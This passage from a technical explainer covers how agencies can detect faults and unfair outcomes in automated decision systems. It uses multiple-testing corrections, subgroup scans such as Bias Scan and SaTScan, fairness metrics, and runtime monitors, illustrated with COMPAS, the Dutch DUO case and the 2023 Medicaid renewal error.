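On a fault-free day, a single cohort has a 0.135% chance of exceeding three standard deviations. An agency that checks 20 cohorts every day will get a false alarm about every 37 days. With 500 cohorts it will get about 0.7 a day, and staff will soon stop investigating them. These figures assume a bell curve. For cohorts of 100 cases, the exact chance of 22 or more denials is 0.34%, so 500 cohorts would produce about 1.7 false alarms a day.

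The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of cohorts. To keep the total chance across 500 cohorts at the 0.135% used for a single cohort, the agency allows each one 0.135% / 500, or 0.00027%. This raises the threshold from 3 to about 4.55 standard deviations. The faulty data source in the running example averages 5.4 standard deviations, which still exceeds the threshold.

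The faulty source passes the threshold by less than those figures suggest. In a cohort of 100 cases, 4.55 standard deviations above the baseline means 27 denials, but the exact chance of reaching 27 is 13 times what the correction permits, so the threshold has to be 30. The faulty source averages 29.6 denials a day, so it reaches 30 on only about half of all days, and the average wait for an alarm grows from one day to two. Checking 500 cohorts instead of one therefore leads to about 18 more wrong denials.

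Cohorts also overlap. With 2,000 cases a day, 500 cohorts of 100 would put each case in 25 cohorts on average. Overlap doesn't change the average number of false alarms, but it makes them arrive together, because one chance run of denials raises the rate in several cohorts at once. The Bonferroni correction remains valid but is stricter than necessary. *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) measured this effect for ten checks on the same growing set of patients. Each check had a false alarm chance of at most 0.5%, which limited the chance of any false alarm across the ten to 5%, but the measured rate was 3%.

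### Controlling the share of false alarms

An agency that can afford to investigate a few false leads may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the average share of flagged cohorts that have nothing wrong with them. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It starts from each cohort's p-value, the chance of a result at least as extreme if nothing is wrong. The agency sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest r for which

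r-th smallest p-value ≤ r × (permitted false discovery rate) / m

The procedure then flags the r cohorts with the smallest p-values. With 500 cohorts and a permitted rate of 10%, the limits are 0.0002, 0.0004, 0.0006, 0.0008 and so on. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.000001, 0.00015, 0.0005, 0.0007 and 0.004. The procedure flags the first four, whereas a Bonferroni correction at the 10% level would flag only the first two.

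The procedure fails under some kinds of dependence between tests, but Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, prove that in large samples it works for overlapping groups when the outcome is yes or no, such as whether someone was denied. Overlap still affects how to read the list. One fault can raise the rate in nine overlapping cohorts, and those nine correct flags allow a tenth that is false and unrelated to the fault.

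A further problem arises when an agency checks every day and acts on the first alarm. If nothing is wrong, the first alarm is false, so 100% of the flags at that moment are false, however strict the threshold. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that this holds for any method whose average time to a false alarm is finite. Rules that avoid this problem by raising the threshold over time can be very slow to detect a fault that starts late, according to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review of the field.

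Dandapanthula and Ramdas instead limit the false discovery rate per unit of monitoring time. Their method can use the daily £1 bets described earlier, with a separate pot of money for each cohort. With K cohorts and a permitted rate of α per day, it flags the r cohorts with the largest pots if each pot holds at least K / (α × r). For 500 cohorts and an α of 1/1,000, a cohort flagged alone needs £500,000, but five flagged together need only £100,000 each. When nothing is wrong, the first false alarm across all 500 cohorts takes at least 1,000 days on average. Monitoring one cohort with the same guarantee required £1,000. The money grows exponentially during a fault, so the faulty data source typically reaches £500,000 after about 156 cases, compared with 82 for £1,000, and the alarm comes on the second day instead of the first. The cohorts may overlap, provided each baseline stays correct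 whatever happens in the others.

### Bias Scan, step by step

These methods still need a list of cohorts. *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (Zhang and Neill, 2016) describes Bias Scan, which instead searches all the subgroups that a set of features can define. A subgroup may include any one or more values of each feature, such as scanners C and D with the three oldest age bands. A feature with five values allows 2⁵ − 1, or 31, selections. Four such features give 31⁴, or about 920,000, subgroups, and five give about 29 million.

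Zhang and Neill designed the scan to find groups whose risk a model over- or underestimates. An agency can use it to find groups with too many denials.

First, the agency gives each case i an expected chance of denial, pᵢ, as it would for a risk-adjusted chart. In the scanner example, every pᵢ is 12%.

Next comes a score for any subgroup S. The score compares two explanations of the outcomes. In one, the expected chances are right. In the other, something has multiplied the odds of denial in S (the chance of denial divided by the chance of approval) by a factor q greater than 1. The score uses whichever q fits best:

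score(S) = maximum over q of [ ln(q) × (denials in S) − sum over S of ln(1 − pᵢ + q × pᵢ) ]

| Subgroup | Cases | Denials | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 2,000 | 254 | 0.5 |
| Scanner C | 400 | 62 | 2.2 |
| Scanner C, over 60 | 80 | 24 | 9.2 |
| Scanner C, over 60, women | 40 | 12 | 4.6 |

A score of 9.2 means the outcomes are about 10,000 times as likely under the second explanation. The score falls if the subgroup includes unaffected cases or leaves out affected ones, so it is highest for the combination with the fault.

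The third step is the search. For a fixed q, the score is a sum of separate contributions from each value of a feature, so the best selection contains exactly the values with positive contributions. As q increases, values drop out of the selection one by one and never return. A feature with five values therefore needs at most five checks instead of 31, and one with 20 values needs at most 20 instead of more than a million. The scan finds the best selection for one feature, holds it fixed, and moves on to the next. In the example, it starts with all cases, selects scanner C, and then selects people over 60. Another pass through the scanners changes nothing, so it stops. This kind of search can stop at a subgroup that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023), which builds on Bias Scan, describes repeating the search from several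 random starting points as a remedy.

Finally, the agency tests whether the highest score could be due to chance. A computer simulates 999 fault-free days by drawing each case's outcome from its expected probability, then runs the whole search on each simulated day and records the highest score. If the real score ranks 12th among all 1,000 scores, its p-value is 0.012. Each simulated search also takes the highest score from the same set of possible subgroups, so the comparison already accounts for the number of subgroups and their overlap.

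The more subgroups a scan searches, the higher the scores it produces by chance. In one of Zhang and Neill's searches, which used six features, a score of 16 had a p-value of 0.035. In a search that broad, scanner C's score of 9.2 from one day of data would probably not stand out, but two days of data would score about 18.

### Two searches of real decisions

Zhang and Neill tried the scan on COMPAS, a tool that scores US defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. They had data on whether 6,172 people reoffended within two years. Among people with more than five earlier offences, the scores implied a reoffending rate of 60%, but the actual rate was 72%. Among people with none, the scores implied 38% and the actual rate was 29%. After correcting the predictions for earlier offences, they scanned again and found that men under 25 reoffended more than predicted (60%, against a prediction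 of 50%). A group of 202 women charged with minor offences reoffended less than predicted (21%, against 38%). The scan found no significant error related to race, although the debate about COMPAS had mostly been about race.

Cherian and Candès applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to a similar set of 6,781 defendants, looking for groups in which the tool wrongly labelled unusually many people as high risk. They flagged nearly every group under 25. This is compatible with the other search's finding that the tool underestimated young men's risk, because the two searches compared different quantities. Young men can reoffend more often than their scores predict, while young people who do not reoffend still get high-risk labels more often than older people who do not reoffend.

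In the second example, the Dutch agency DUO used a simple rule-based score from 2012 to 2023 to help choose which student grant recipients to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The score depended on type of education, age and distance from the parents' address. It contributed to discrimination against students with a non-European migration background, which went unnoticed for more than ten years. In 2024 the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

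In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) asked whether a search could have found the problem without data on any student's background. They ran software on the records of 214,599 students from 2014, repeatedly splitting them into clusters with different rates of high-risk labels. They formed the clusters on 80% of the data and tested the differences on the other 20%.

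| Cluster | Students | Labelled high risk | Estimated share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The differences in high-risk labels are weaker evidence than they look, because the software formed its clusters from the same three features that determine the score. The last column is better evidence, because Holstege and colleagues estimated it from national statistics that the clustering had not used. But an earlier audit had already found the disparity, so the search confirmed a known problem. The table also doesn't show how many labels were wrong, since DUO had checked only 3,179 of the students in the two years the study covered.

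### Scans of live data

Public health departments have the most experience of running such searches every day. New York City's health department has run them daily since 2014 with the free program SaTScan, as Levin-Rector, Kulldorff and colleagues (2024) explain in *Prospective Spatiotemporal Cluster Detection Using SaTScan*. For each disease, the program searches areas of many sizes across the city and recent periods of different lengths. If an area had 2.3% of the city's earlier cases and the city has 100 cases in the current period, the expected count for that area is 2.3. The program scores any excess with a likelihood ratio, as Bias Scan does. To test whether the highest score could be due to chance, it shuffles the dates among the cases up to 999 times, repeating the search after each shuffle.

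Shuffling removes the need for a model of expected outcomes and automatically accounts for seasonal changes. But the method compares shares, so if an agency used it on denials, it would miss a fault that raised every cohort's denials by the same proportion. A sudden fall in denials in other cohorts could also make an unaffected cohort look suspicious.

A daily test at the usual 5% level would give a false signal for each disease every 20 days on average. The department instead looks at clusters that chance would produce no more than once in 100 days.

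*Applying prospective tree-temporal scan statistics to genomic surveillance data* (Greene, Latash and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer version that searches a tree instead of a map. The tree divides a germ's broad genetic types into narrower ones. In June 2023, the scan flagged a coronavirus variant from 11 cases, seven weeks before the World Health Organization named it a variant of interest. In a year of weekly scans for salmonella, it found 17 clusters. Two came from duplicate records, and the other 15 were worth investigating, though investigators could not explain seven of them. At the department's threshold, chance alone could have produced up to about four clusters in that time.

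Health insurers' records suit the same method, because diagnosis codes already form a tree. *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance*, a review of 44 studies, found that researchers have used it on insurance claims to look for side effects of drugs and vaccines. An insurer could check whether denials have risen for all imaging, for one kind of scan, or for that scan on one part of the body.

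### Finding slices where a model performs badly

Machine-learning engineers search for slices, groups of cases on which a model makes unusually many errors. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) introduced a tool for this called Slice Finder. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) explains that a later tool, SliceLine, first scores each feature value on its own, then pairs of values, then larger combinations up to a set limit. When a slice is too small, for example, SliceLine discards it along with every narrower slice inside it, which saves much of the computation. Other tools can search images without recorded features. *CASPER* (2026) summarises one of them, Domino, which groups images by a numerical representation of their content and then looks for a phrase that describes each group.

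Slice-finding usually needs the correct answer for each case, which an agency seldom has soon after a decision. The agency could instead search for slices using the difference between actual and expected denials. Each SliceLine slice can include only one value of a feature, so if scanners C and D shared a fault, SliceLine would report two slices where Bias Scan could report one. Bias Scan gains most from grouping weak signals. In Zhang and Neill's simulations, it found bias spread over several related combinations of feature values about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for a standard regression method. The regression did better when the bias was in a single combination of two or three features.

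### What a search can miss or invent

Very small cohorts cannot trigger an alarm quickly. If the baseline denial rate is 12% and the system denies all four of a cohort's cases in a day, the probability by chance is 0.12⁴, or about 1 in 4,800. That is far from enough under a Bonferroni correction for 500 cohorts, which would require seven denials out of seven. Pooling two days of cases solves the problem here. Three denials mean little at a 12% baseline, but disease scans can work with so few cases because the diseases are rare. *Detection of Acute Hepatitis C Outbreaks in California Using SaTScan* simulated a scan that flagged a cluster of only three cases, two of them from a known outbreak.

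If the agency never recorded which scanner read each form, the strongest signal left is the rise to 15.5% among everyone over 60. Late labels cause a similar problem. Greene and colleagues' scan missed one group of coronavirus variants for more than a month because the laboratory software still labeled them with an older name.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle. Greene and colleagues' coronavirus scan covered 200 branches in 4 minutes and 15 seconds, including the simulations. Staff time to investigate the results is likely to run out before computing time does.

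A flexible search can also fit noise. Zhang and Neill's group of 202 women included those with COMPAS scores of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 10 but not 4, 5, 7 or 8. That pattern has no obvious explanation, so the scan probably picked the scores that happened to fit. Disease scans that allow areas of any shape have the same weakness, and Levin-Rector and colleagues write that they often find "spindly, octopus-like clusters". To address this, Zhang and Neill penalize complicated subgroups. The penalty reduced the number of features defining the women's group from five to three and lowered its scan score only from 17 to 16.

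Testing a flagged subgroup on fresh data is a stronger check. When Zhang and Neill searched half of a dataset for biases and then checked the other half, the biases were still there but smaller. An agency that decides cases every day can use the next day's decisions for this test. Slow deterioration within a small group is still hard to detect, and *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists it as an open problem.

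### Comparing cases just inside and just outside

A flagged combination of features shows where the excess denials are. Comparing its denial rate with the rates for combinations that differ from it in only one feature can help the agency explain them.

| Group | Cases a day | Denials | Denial rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60, scanner C | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| Next age band down, scanner C | 80 | 10 | 12% |
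| Over 60, other scanners | 320 | 38 | 12% |

If scanner C misread every form, the rate would also be high for the younger group. If the software applied a wrong rule about age, the rate would be high for people over 60 on every scanner. The most likely cause is therefore something that older applicants send and scanner C handles badly.

Staff can then read the flagged cases. Suppose 16 of the 80 contain a letter from one pension provider and the system denied all 16. It denied eight of the other 64, close to the normal rate. A search for the same letter turns up a few younger applicants whom scanner C also failed, so age was only a rough marker for the letter. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns of this problem with automated slice-finding, because a model often does badly on the slice a program finds but not on the whole group that the slice seems to represent.

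The timing of the rise in denials can narrow the search further. SaTScan plots actual and expected cases inside and outside a cluster, before and after it began. A similar chart of denials would show whether the rise started on the day of a scanner update or when the pension provider redesigned its letter.

Some scans build in the comparison with neighbours. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2026) develops a version of Bias Scan that compares each subgroup of a legally protected class with the equivalent people outside that class. This makes the scan less likely to flag a subgroup for a feature it shares with its comparison group.

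To confirm the cause, staff can rescan the 16 letters on a different scanner. If the amounts differ, the agency can search its records for every case that involved that letter and scanner C, including those from before the alarm.

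## Fairness metrics as alarms, and what they miss

The alarms and searches described so far compare each cohort's denial rate with an expected rate. An agency can also use a fairness metric, which measures how decisions or errors differ between groups of people. Researchers designed most of these metrics for auditing a model on a fixed set of data, but an agency can recompute one every day and raise an alarm when it changes.

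### Four common metrics

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a benefit, and careful reviewers later establish who qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 800 | 600 |
| Approved | 780 | 560 |
| Qualified and approved | 760 | 540 |

The demographic parity difference is the gap between the groups' approval rates. Here it is 78% − 56%, or 22 percentage points.

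The ratio of selection rates is the lower approval rate divided by the higher one, here 56 / 78, or 0.72. Under the four-fifths rule, US officials who enforce employment law generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact on the group with the lower rate.

Equal opportunity compares approval rates among qualified people only. The system approved 760 of the 800 qualified people in group A (95%) and 540 of the 600 in group B (90%), a gap of 5 points. Most of the 22-point gap therefore comes from the difference in how many people qualified.

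Calibration by group applies to systems that give each person a score. If the scores are calibrated by group, 70% of the people in each group with a score of 70% turn out to qualify.

An agency can compute the first two metrics on the day of the decision, because they require only the decision and the person's group. The other two require knowing who deserved approval, which the agency can learn only later. A lender may never learn this about the people it refuses, since they have no loan to repay.

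In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) simulated an outside auditor who checks a system's decisions one at a time and stops when the evidence is strong enough. The auditor needed significantly more cases to test for equal opportunity than for demographic parity. They attribute this to the smaller pool of usable cases, since equal opportunity counts only qualified people. The simulated auditor had the correct answers from the start, but a benefits agency would have to pay reviewers to find them.

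### The four-fifths rule as a daily alarm

The four-fifths rule comes from 1978 hiring guidelines that cover race, sex and ethnic group. Under the 2024 edition, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) can count a gap smaller than the rule's threshold as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers, in which case officials can look at a longer period. The EEOC has been planning to rescind parts of the guidelines, and its agenda projected final action in November 2026, according to the National Law Review.

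The four-fifths rule works poorly as a daily alarm. In the running example, the fault cuts the approval rate for the faulty data source from 88% to 70.4%, which is exactly four-fifths of 88%. The ratio therefore falls below 0.8 on only about half the days when the fault is present, whereas the control chart for that cohort almost always raises an alarm on the first day. The rule also raises false alarms in small cohorts. If a cohort has ten cases a day, three denials are enough to break the rule, and chance alone produces at least that many on about one fault-free day in nine.

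The result also depends on whether the ratio compares approval rates or denial rates. If a system denies 2% of one group and 20% of another, the approval rates are 98% and 80%. Their ratio is 0.82, which passes, even though the system denies the second group ten times as often.

### Why the metrics conflict

A perfect system would approve 800 people in group A and 600 in group B. Its equal opportunity gap would be zero, but its demographic parity difference would be 20 points, and its approval-rate ratio of 0.75 would fail the four-fifths rule. The agency could equalise the approval rates only by refusing qualified people in group A or approving unqualified people in group B.

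Calibration can conflict with equal opportunity too. A system might give each applicant a high or low score and approve everyone with a high one. If 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers qualify in both groups, the scores are calibrated.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| High scores | 500 | 250 |
| Qualified people with high scores | 400 | 200 |
| Qualified people with low scores | 100 | 150 |
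| Share of qualified people approved | 80% | 57% |

A high score means the same thing in both groups, yet the system refuses 20% of the qualified people in group C and 43% of those in group D. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a general result of this kind in a 2017 paper. If a score is calibrated in both groups, its average must differ between the groups for qualified people, unqualified people or both. The only exceptions are when the groups qualify at the same rate or the score predicts perfectly.

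The long dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, is partly about which metric to use. Zhang and Neill found no significant error related to race in its predictions, while *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a system whose true and false positive rates differ widely between Black and white Americans. These findings can both be correct because they use different metrics.

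When groups qualify at different rates, even a system that makes no mistakes will show a gap on at least one metric, so an agency has to choose which to monitor. Where the law defines who is entitled to a benefit, equal opportunity is the closest match to what the law requires, but measuring it depends on reviewers' answers, which arrive late. Approval rates are available immediately and can serve as the daily alarm, provided the agency knows how large a gap to expect.

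### What a runtime monitor returns

The fairness toolkits AIF360 and Fairlearn check a model once, not over time, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026). A runtime monitor updates its estimate while the system runs. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, define such a monitor as a function that takes a sequence of outcomes and returns an interval that contains the true value with high confidence. After 10,000 decisions, for example, it might return a demographic parity difference of 3 to 7 points with 95% confidence.

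*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) calls a monitor pointwise sound if, at any given moment, its interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. If such a monitor runs long enough, at least one of its intervals will almost certainly be wrong. With a uniformly sound monitor, there is a 95% chance that every interval in the run is right. Its intervals are wider, but an agency that checks every day and acts on the first alarm needs this stronger guarantee.

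The estimate describes the system's actual record, which can differ from what designers would expect on average. Suppose an agency tosses a coin to choose between two programs. One approves 90% of group A and 10% of group B, and the other does the reverse. Averaged over the coin toss, each group has a 50% chance of approval, but whichever program the agency installs will produce an 80-point gap for as long as it runs.

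Cano and colleagues point out that a monitor can always calculate a metric over the decisions so far, but can't estimate its long-run average without assumptions about future decisions. For example, a system might refuse everyone in the first million cases and approve everyone afterwards. Nobody who had seen only those million cases could distinguish it from a system that refuses everyone forever.

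Henzinger and colleagues assume that the process is a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next event depends only on the current state, and that the bank or agency does not change its criteria. If the monitor cannot observe some relevant features of the applicants, they also assume that the process has settled into a stable pattern and that somebody can supply an upper limit on its mixing time, roughly the number of steps until its starting state has little effect on its current state.

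These assumptions can greatly increase the number of observations a monitor needs. Henzinger and colleagues simulated a bank with 171 states, many of them hidden from the monitor, and used a very cautious limit of about 170,000 steps on the mixing time. After some 700 million steps, the monitor's best estimate of the gap in approval rates had nearly settled, but its 95% interval still ran from −100 to +100 points, which covers every possible value. Reducing the margin of error to 10 points would take about a trillion observations, or 1.4 million years at 2,000 a day. If the cases were independent, a standard formula would guarantee the same margin with about 880 cases in each group, or roughly one day of the example agency's work.

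Each update took 47 microseconds on average, so computing time was not the difficulty. In a second simulation, a tighter limit on the mixing time (7.45 steps instead of 204.94) made the intervals much narrower. Henzinger and colleagues also built a monitor for processes with no hidden states. This monitor requires fewer assumptions and gives more precise estimates.

A monitor that averages over its whole history reacts slowly to a new fault. Suppose two groups have had equal denial rates for a year, and then a fault raises one group's rate by 17.6 percentage points. Ten days later, the average gap since the start of monitoring is still less than half a percentage point. To catch new faults, the agency should calculate the gap over a recent window, such as the past week.

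### FairMon and the problem of chance gaps

FairMon, the tool that Baumeister and colleagues describe, can calculate gaps over such windows. The user writes a trigger, for instance that two groups' approval rates must not differ by more than 5 points. The tool updates the rates as decisions arrive, plots them, and marks each time the difference crosses the limit.

Baumeister and colleagues tried FairMon on the Google Play Store's content moderation decisions. European Union law requires very large platforms to give a statement of reasons for each moderation decision, and a public database collects these statements. For December 2025, FairMon compared the daily share of automated decisions across languages. For Italian and English, the share stayed above 90% all month. For German, it often fell below 80% but came close to 100% at weekends. Baumeister and colleagues suggest that the platform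 may have too few moderators fluent in some languages. The weekend pattern suggests that staff working hours also matter. The figures don't show whether users of any language received worse decisions.

FairMon's example triggers compare the estimated gap directly with a fixed limit, so chance can set them off. If two groups each have 100 cases a day and a true denial rate of 12%, their daily rates will differ by more than 5 percentage points on about one day in four. An optional FairMon setting reduces this problem by pulling an estimate towards an expected value when there are few cases.

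*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* describes two other approaches. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify recalculates a metric for each window and sends an alert only if the confidence interval falls outside an allowed range. This prevents many false alarms but can miss a gap that is slightly too large in every window. The paper's own monitor is a CUSUM, which adds up these small excesses.

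### Betting on pairs of cases

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, apply the betting test described earlier, a type of e-process, to gaps between groups. The gambler takes one case from each group. If Y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, each pair multiplies the money by

1 + λ × (Y_A − Y_B)

where λ is the stake. With a λ of 0.5, the money grows by half if the system approves only the person from group A. It falls by half if the system approves only the person from group B, and otherwise stays the same. If the groups have equal approval rates, the average multiplier is 1, so the money does not grow on average. In Chugg and colleagues' version, λ starts at zero and adjusts after each pair, which lets the gambler learn which group the system favours.

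In the running example, the agency could pair each case from the faulty data source with a case from another source. With a fixed λ of 0.5, £1 would typically become £100 after about 98 pairs, or one day of the cohort's cases. The earlier bet against a known baseline took about 55 cases, but with pairs the agency doesn't need to know the baseline. If a new law reduces both groups' approval rates equally, the game stays fair and there are no extra false alarms.

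An agency that wants to ignore very small gaps can subtract a tolerance, ε, from the difference inside the brackets and run a second bet in the other direction. The number of cases needed then grows roughly with 1 / (gap − ε)². With a tolerance of 5 points, detecting a gap of 6 points takes about 25 times as many cases as detecting a gap of 10. Pitsiorlas and colleagues saw the same effect in their simulated audits, which often ended inconclusively when the gap was close to the tolerance.

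Chugg and colleagues tested the betting method on models that violated equal opportunity, including one for credit defaults with a gap of about 3 points and one for health insurance with a gap of about 6. They compared it with permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels to estimate how often chance would produce such a large gap. When they repeated a permutation test on batch after batch without correcting for the repetition, it occasionally detected unfairness sooner than the betting method, but only at settings where it also flagged fair models more than half the time. A corrected version had far fewer false alarms but was slower than the betting method.

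In another experiment, an unfair model replaced a fair one after 400 steps. Even the corrected permutation test sometimes had a false alarm rate above 10%, the highest limit in any setting. The betting test's rate stayed within its limits.

### The Medicaid renewal error

All these methods can give the wrong answer if the agency assumes that a correct system would produce equal rates for two groups. A 2023 error in US Medicaid renewals shows why.

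During the COVID-19 pandemic, states had to keep people enrolled in Medicaid. When that requirement ended, they had to check everyone's eligibility again. Federal rules tell a state to look first at information it already has, such as wage records, renew anyone whose eligibility it can confirm, and send forms only to the rest.

Many states' systems applied this test to whole households. If one member appeared ineligible, the system sent the household a form, and if nobody replied, the whole household lost coverage. Georgetown CCF's *Breaking News*, from a Georgetown University centre that studies children's health coverage, explains that the regulation requires a separate decision for each person. The error mainly harmed children because every state has higher income limits for children than for parents, so a parent can earn too much to qualify while the child remains eligible.

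An example with 100 households, each with one adult and one child, shows how the error changes the figures. State data confirm that 80 of the children and 40 of their parents still qualify. Half of the households that receive a form don't reply, and everyone who replies keeps their coverage.

| | Tested by person | Tested by household |
|---|---|---|
| Adults renewed automatically | 40 | 40 |
| Children renewed automatically | 80 | 40 |
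| Adults who lose coverage | 30 | 30 |
| Children who lose coverage | 10 | 30 |

Because of the error, 20 more children lose coverage, and the rates for children and adults become identical. An alarm set to detect any gap between the groups would go off when the system worked correctly and stop when the error appeared.

Georgetown CCF made this point about the real figures. Because children should qualify more often, equal rates of automatic renewal, or equal rates of coverage loss for unreturned paperwork, suggest that a state is making the error. Another possible sign is that children's share of the people losing coverage is close to their share of enrollees. In the example, children are half of enrollees, and they make up 25% of those who lose coverage under the correct test and 50% under the household test.

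CMS found the error while monitoring the renewals, and there is no evidence that anyone found it through this comparison. Georgetown CCF published the signs of the error on 30 August 2023, the day CMS announced it. Georgetown CCF also judged that the error had been a key cause of wrongful coverage losses for a decade. It asked for states to report separate figures for children and adults, which outsiders would need to make the comparison.

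CMS gave every state 14 days to check its system. By 21 September, 29 states and Washington, D.C., had reported the error, and nearly 500,000 people were to regain coverage, according to CMS's *Coverage for Half a Million Children and Families Will Be Reinstated* (2023). Nevada and Pennsylvania each identified more than 100,000 affected people, according to Georgetown CCF's *CMS Takes Swift Action to Require States to Address Medicaid Auto-Renewal Errors*.

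These figures depended on the states' own assessments and covered only this error. Texas told CMS that it tested each person correctly. But Georgetown CCF reports that Texas was renewing almost no one automatically and had already ended coverage for 500,000 to 750,000 children.

### Comparing a gap with its expected size

An alarm for renewals should therefore measure how far the gap is from its expected size, g. In standard deviations, this is

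z = (r_A − r_B − g) / √(r_A × (1 − r_A) / n_A + r_B × (1 − r_B) / n_B)

where r is each group's renewal rate and n is its number of cases. In the example, a correct system would renew 80% of children and 40% of adults, so g is 40 points. If a state drew 100 children and 100 adults from different households and found renewal rates of 40% for both, z would be −0.40 / 0.069, or −5.8. With g set to zero, z would also be zero and the state would see no problem. The betting test can use an expected gap too, in place of the tolerance.

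The hard part is choosing g. If a state had estimated it from past renewals, it would have built the error into the alarm, since the error had probably existed for years. The eligibility rules are a better source. The state could apply each person's income limit to its wage data to calculate how many children and adults should pass, then have staff check the result by reviewing a random sample of files by hand. If the calculation leaves g uncertain, say between 30 and 45 points, the alarm should go off only when the gap is clearly outside that range.

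Equal rates also don't prove the error, because adults without children have Medicaid in many states and can raise or lower the adult rate for reasons unrelated to household testing. A reviewer can find out whether the error occurred by reading a few files in which a child lost coverage and checking whether the state's data had confirmed that child's eligibility.

### Faults that leave the gap unchanged

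A fault that harms everyone equally may not widen any gap between groups. Suppose a system normally approves 90% of one group and 80% of another, and a fault then makes it refuse a random fifth of all cases. The approval rates fall to 72% and 64%. The ratio between them stays at 0.89, but the difference shrinks from 10 points to 8, so by that measure the system looks slightly fairer even though it is wrongly refusing many more people. The fault in Michigan's MiDAS may have been of this kind, if its false fraud findings fell on all groups alike. An agency needs an alarm on the overall denial rate as well as on the gaps.

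Two errors can also cancel out. The next table shows a system that normally denies 60 of the 500 people (12%) in each cell. A fault adds 50 denials among younger men and 50 among older women.

| Denials | Younger | Older | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 110 of 500 | 60 of 500 | 170 of 1,000 |
| Women | 60 of 500 | 110 of 500 | 170 of 1,000 |
| Total | 170 of 1,000 | 170 of 1,000 | 340 of 2,000 |

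Men and women have the same denial rate, and so do younger and older people, but two combinations of sex and age have a rate of 22%. Researchers call this pattern fairness gerrymandering. Only a search across combinations of features would find those two groups.

Errors at different stages of a process can also cancel out. A document reader might wrongly reject more women while a later check wrongly rejects more men. Employers can easily overlook this in hiring because, under the EEOC's guidelines, officials do not usually expect them to examine the separate stages if the process as a whole shows no adverse impact. An organisation looking for faults should still examine each stage.

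Wrong approvals can offset wrong refusals in a group's denial rate. If a fault swaps the files of two applicants in the same group, one qualified and one not, the system refuses the qualified applicant and approves the other. The group's denial rate does not change, so demographic parity cannot reveal the fault. Equal opportunity can reveal it once reviewers have established who was qualified.

### Missing data and lawful differences

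To compare groups, the agency must know who belongs to each one. When it estimates group membership from names and addresses, its mistakes make the gap look smaller, as in the earlier example where a true gap of 10 points appeared as 6. The number of cases needed to detect a gap is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so the agency would need about 2.8 times as many cases to detect the 6-point gap as the 10-point one.

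Missing information can do more damage, because when a broken data feed leaves people's ethnicity unrecorded, they drop out of every comparison by ethnicity. An employer might also prefer not to collect data that could be used against it. The EEOC's guidelines discourage this by letting officials infer adverse impact when an employer has kept no records and employs unusually few people from a group.

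Some gaps have a lawful explanation. Suppose an agency denies 5% of low-income applicants and 40% of high-income applicants in both group A and group B. If 20% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B have high incomes, the overall denial rates are 12% and 19%. The 7-point gap comes entirely from a rule the agency is supposed to apply.

Conditional statistical parity deals with this by comparing only people who are alike in certain legitimate factors, in this case income. Chugg and colleagues' betting test can use this metric. But the metric will hide a fault that has altered one of those factors, such as the misread incomes in the running example.

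The choice of factors can also hide discrimination. The Dutch student finance agency's risk score used only three factors, so students who were alike in all three got the same score, whatever their background. A comparison that treated all three as legitimate would therefore have found no disparity.

### Disparities already in the baseline

Group comparisons can reveal a fault that was present before monitoring began, which an alarm based on past rates cannot. In the earlier case, the agency started monitoring too late and accepted 29.6% as normal. A comparison with everyone else would show a gap of 17.6 points, or about 3.8 standard deviations, on the first day. The agency could make this comparison even for a new system with no history.

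In the Dutch case, the discrimination went unnoticed for more than ten years. The rule was in place throughout, so an alarm designed to detect changes would have had little to detect. A comparison by migration background in the first year could have prompted somebody to ask whether the agency had good reasons for using the three factors.

Comparing two groups requires no baseline, but it detects faults more slowly. Suppose the example agency's 2,000 daily cases are split evenly between two groups and all 100 cases from the faulty source belong to one of them. That group's denial rate rises from 12% to 13.8%. On a chart with a correct baseline for the group, the expected excess would reach three standard deviations in about three days. A comparison of the two groups would take about six, because the second group's rate also varies by chance. An agency that runs both can use the chart to catch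 new faults quickly and the comparison to check whether its baseline is right.

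## Testing whether one group is over-represented among complaints

Journalists, legal-aid groups and some regulators have complaints but no decision records, so they can't calculate a denial rate. If they know roughly who applies, they can use the method in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025), which compares each group's share of the complaints with its share of everyone the system handled. A group that makes up 5% of applicants but 12% of complainants may be getting worse decisions, or its members may complain more.

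### The hypotheses and the running count

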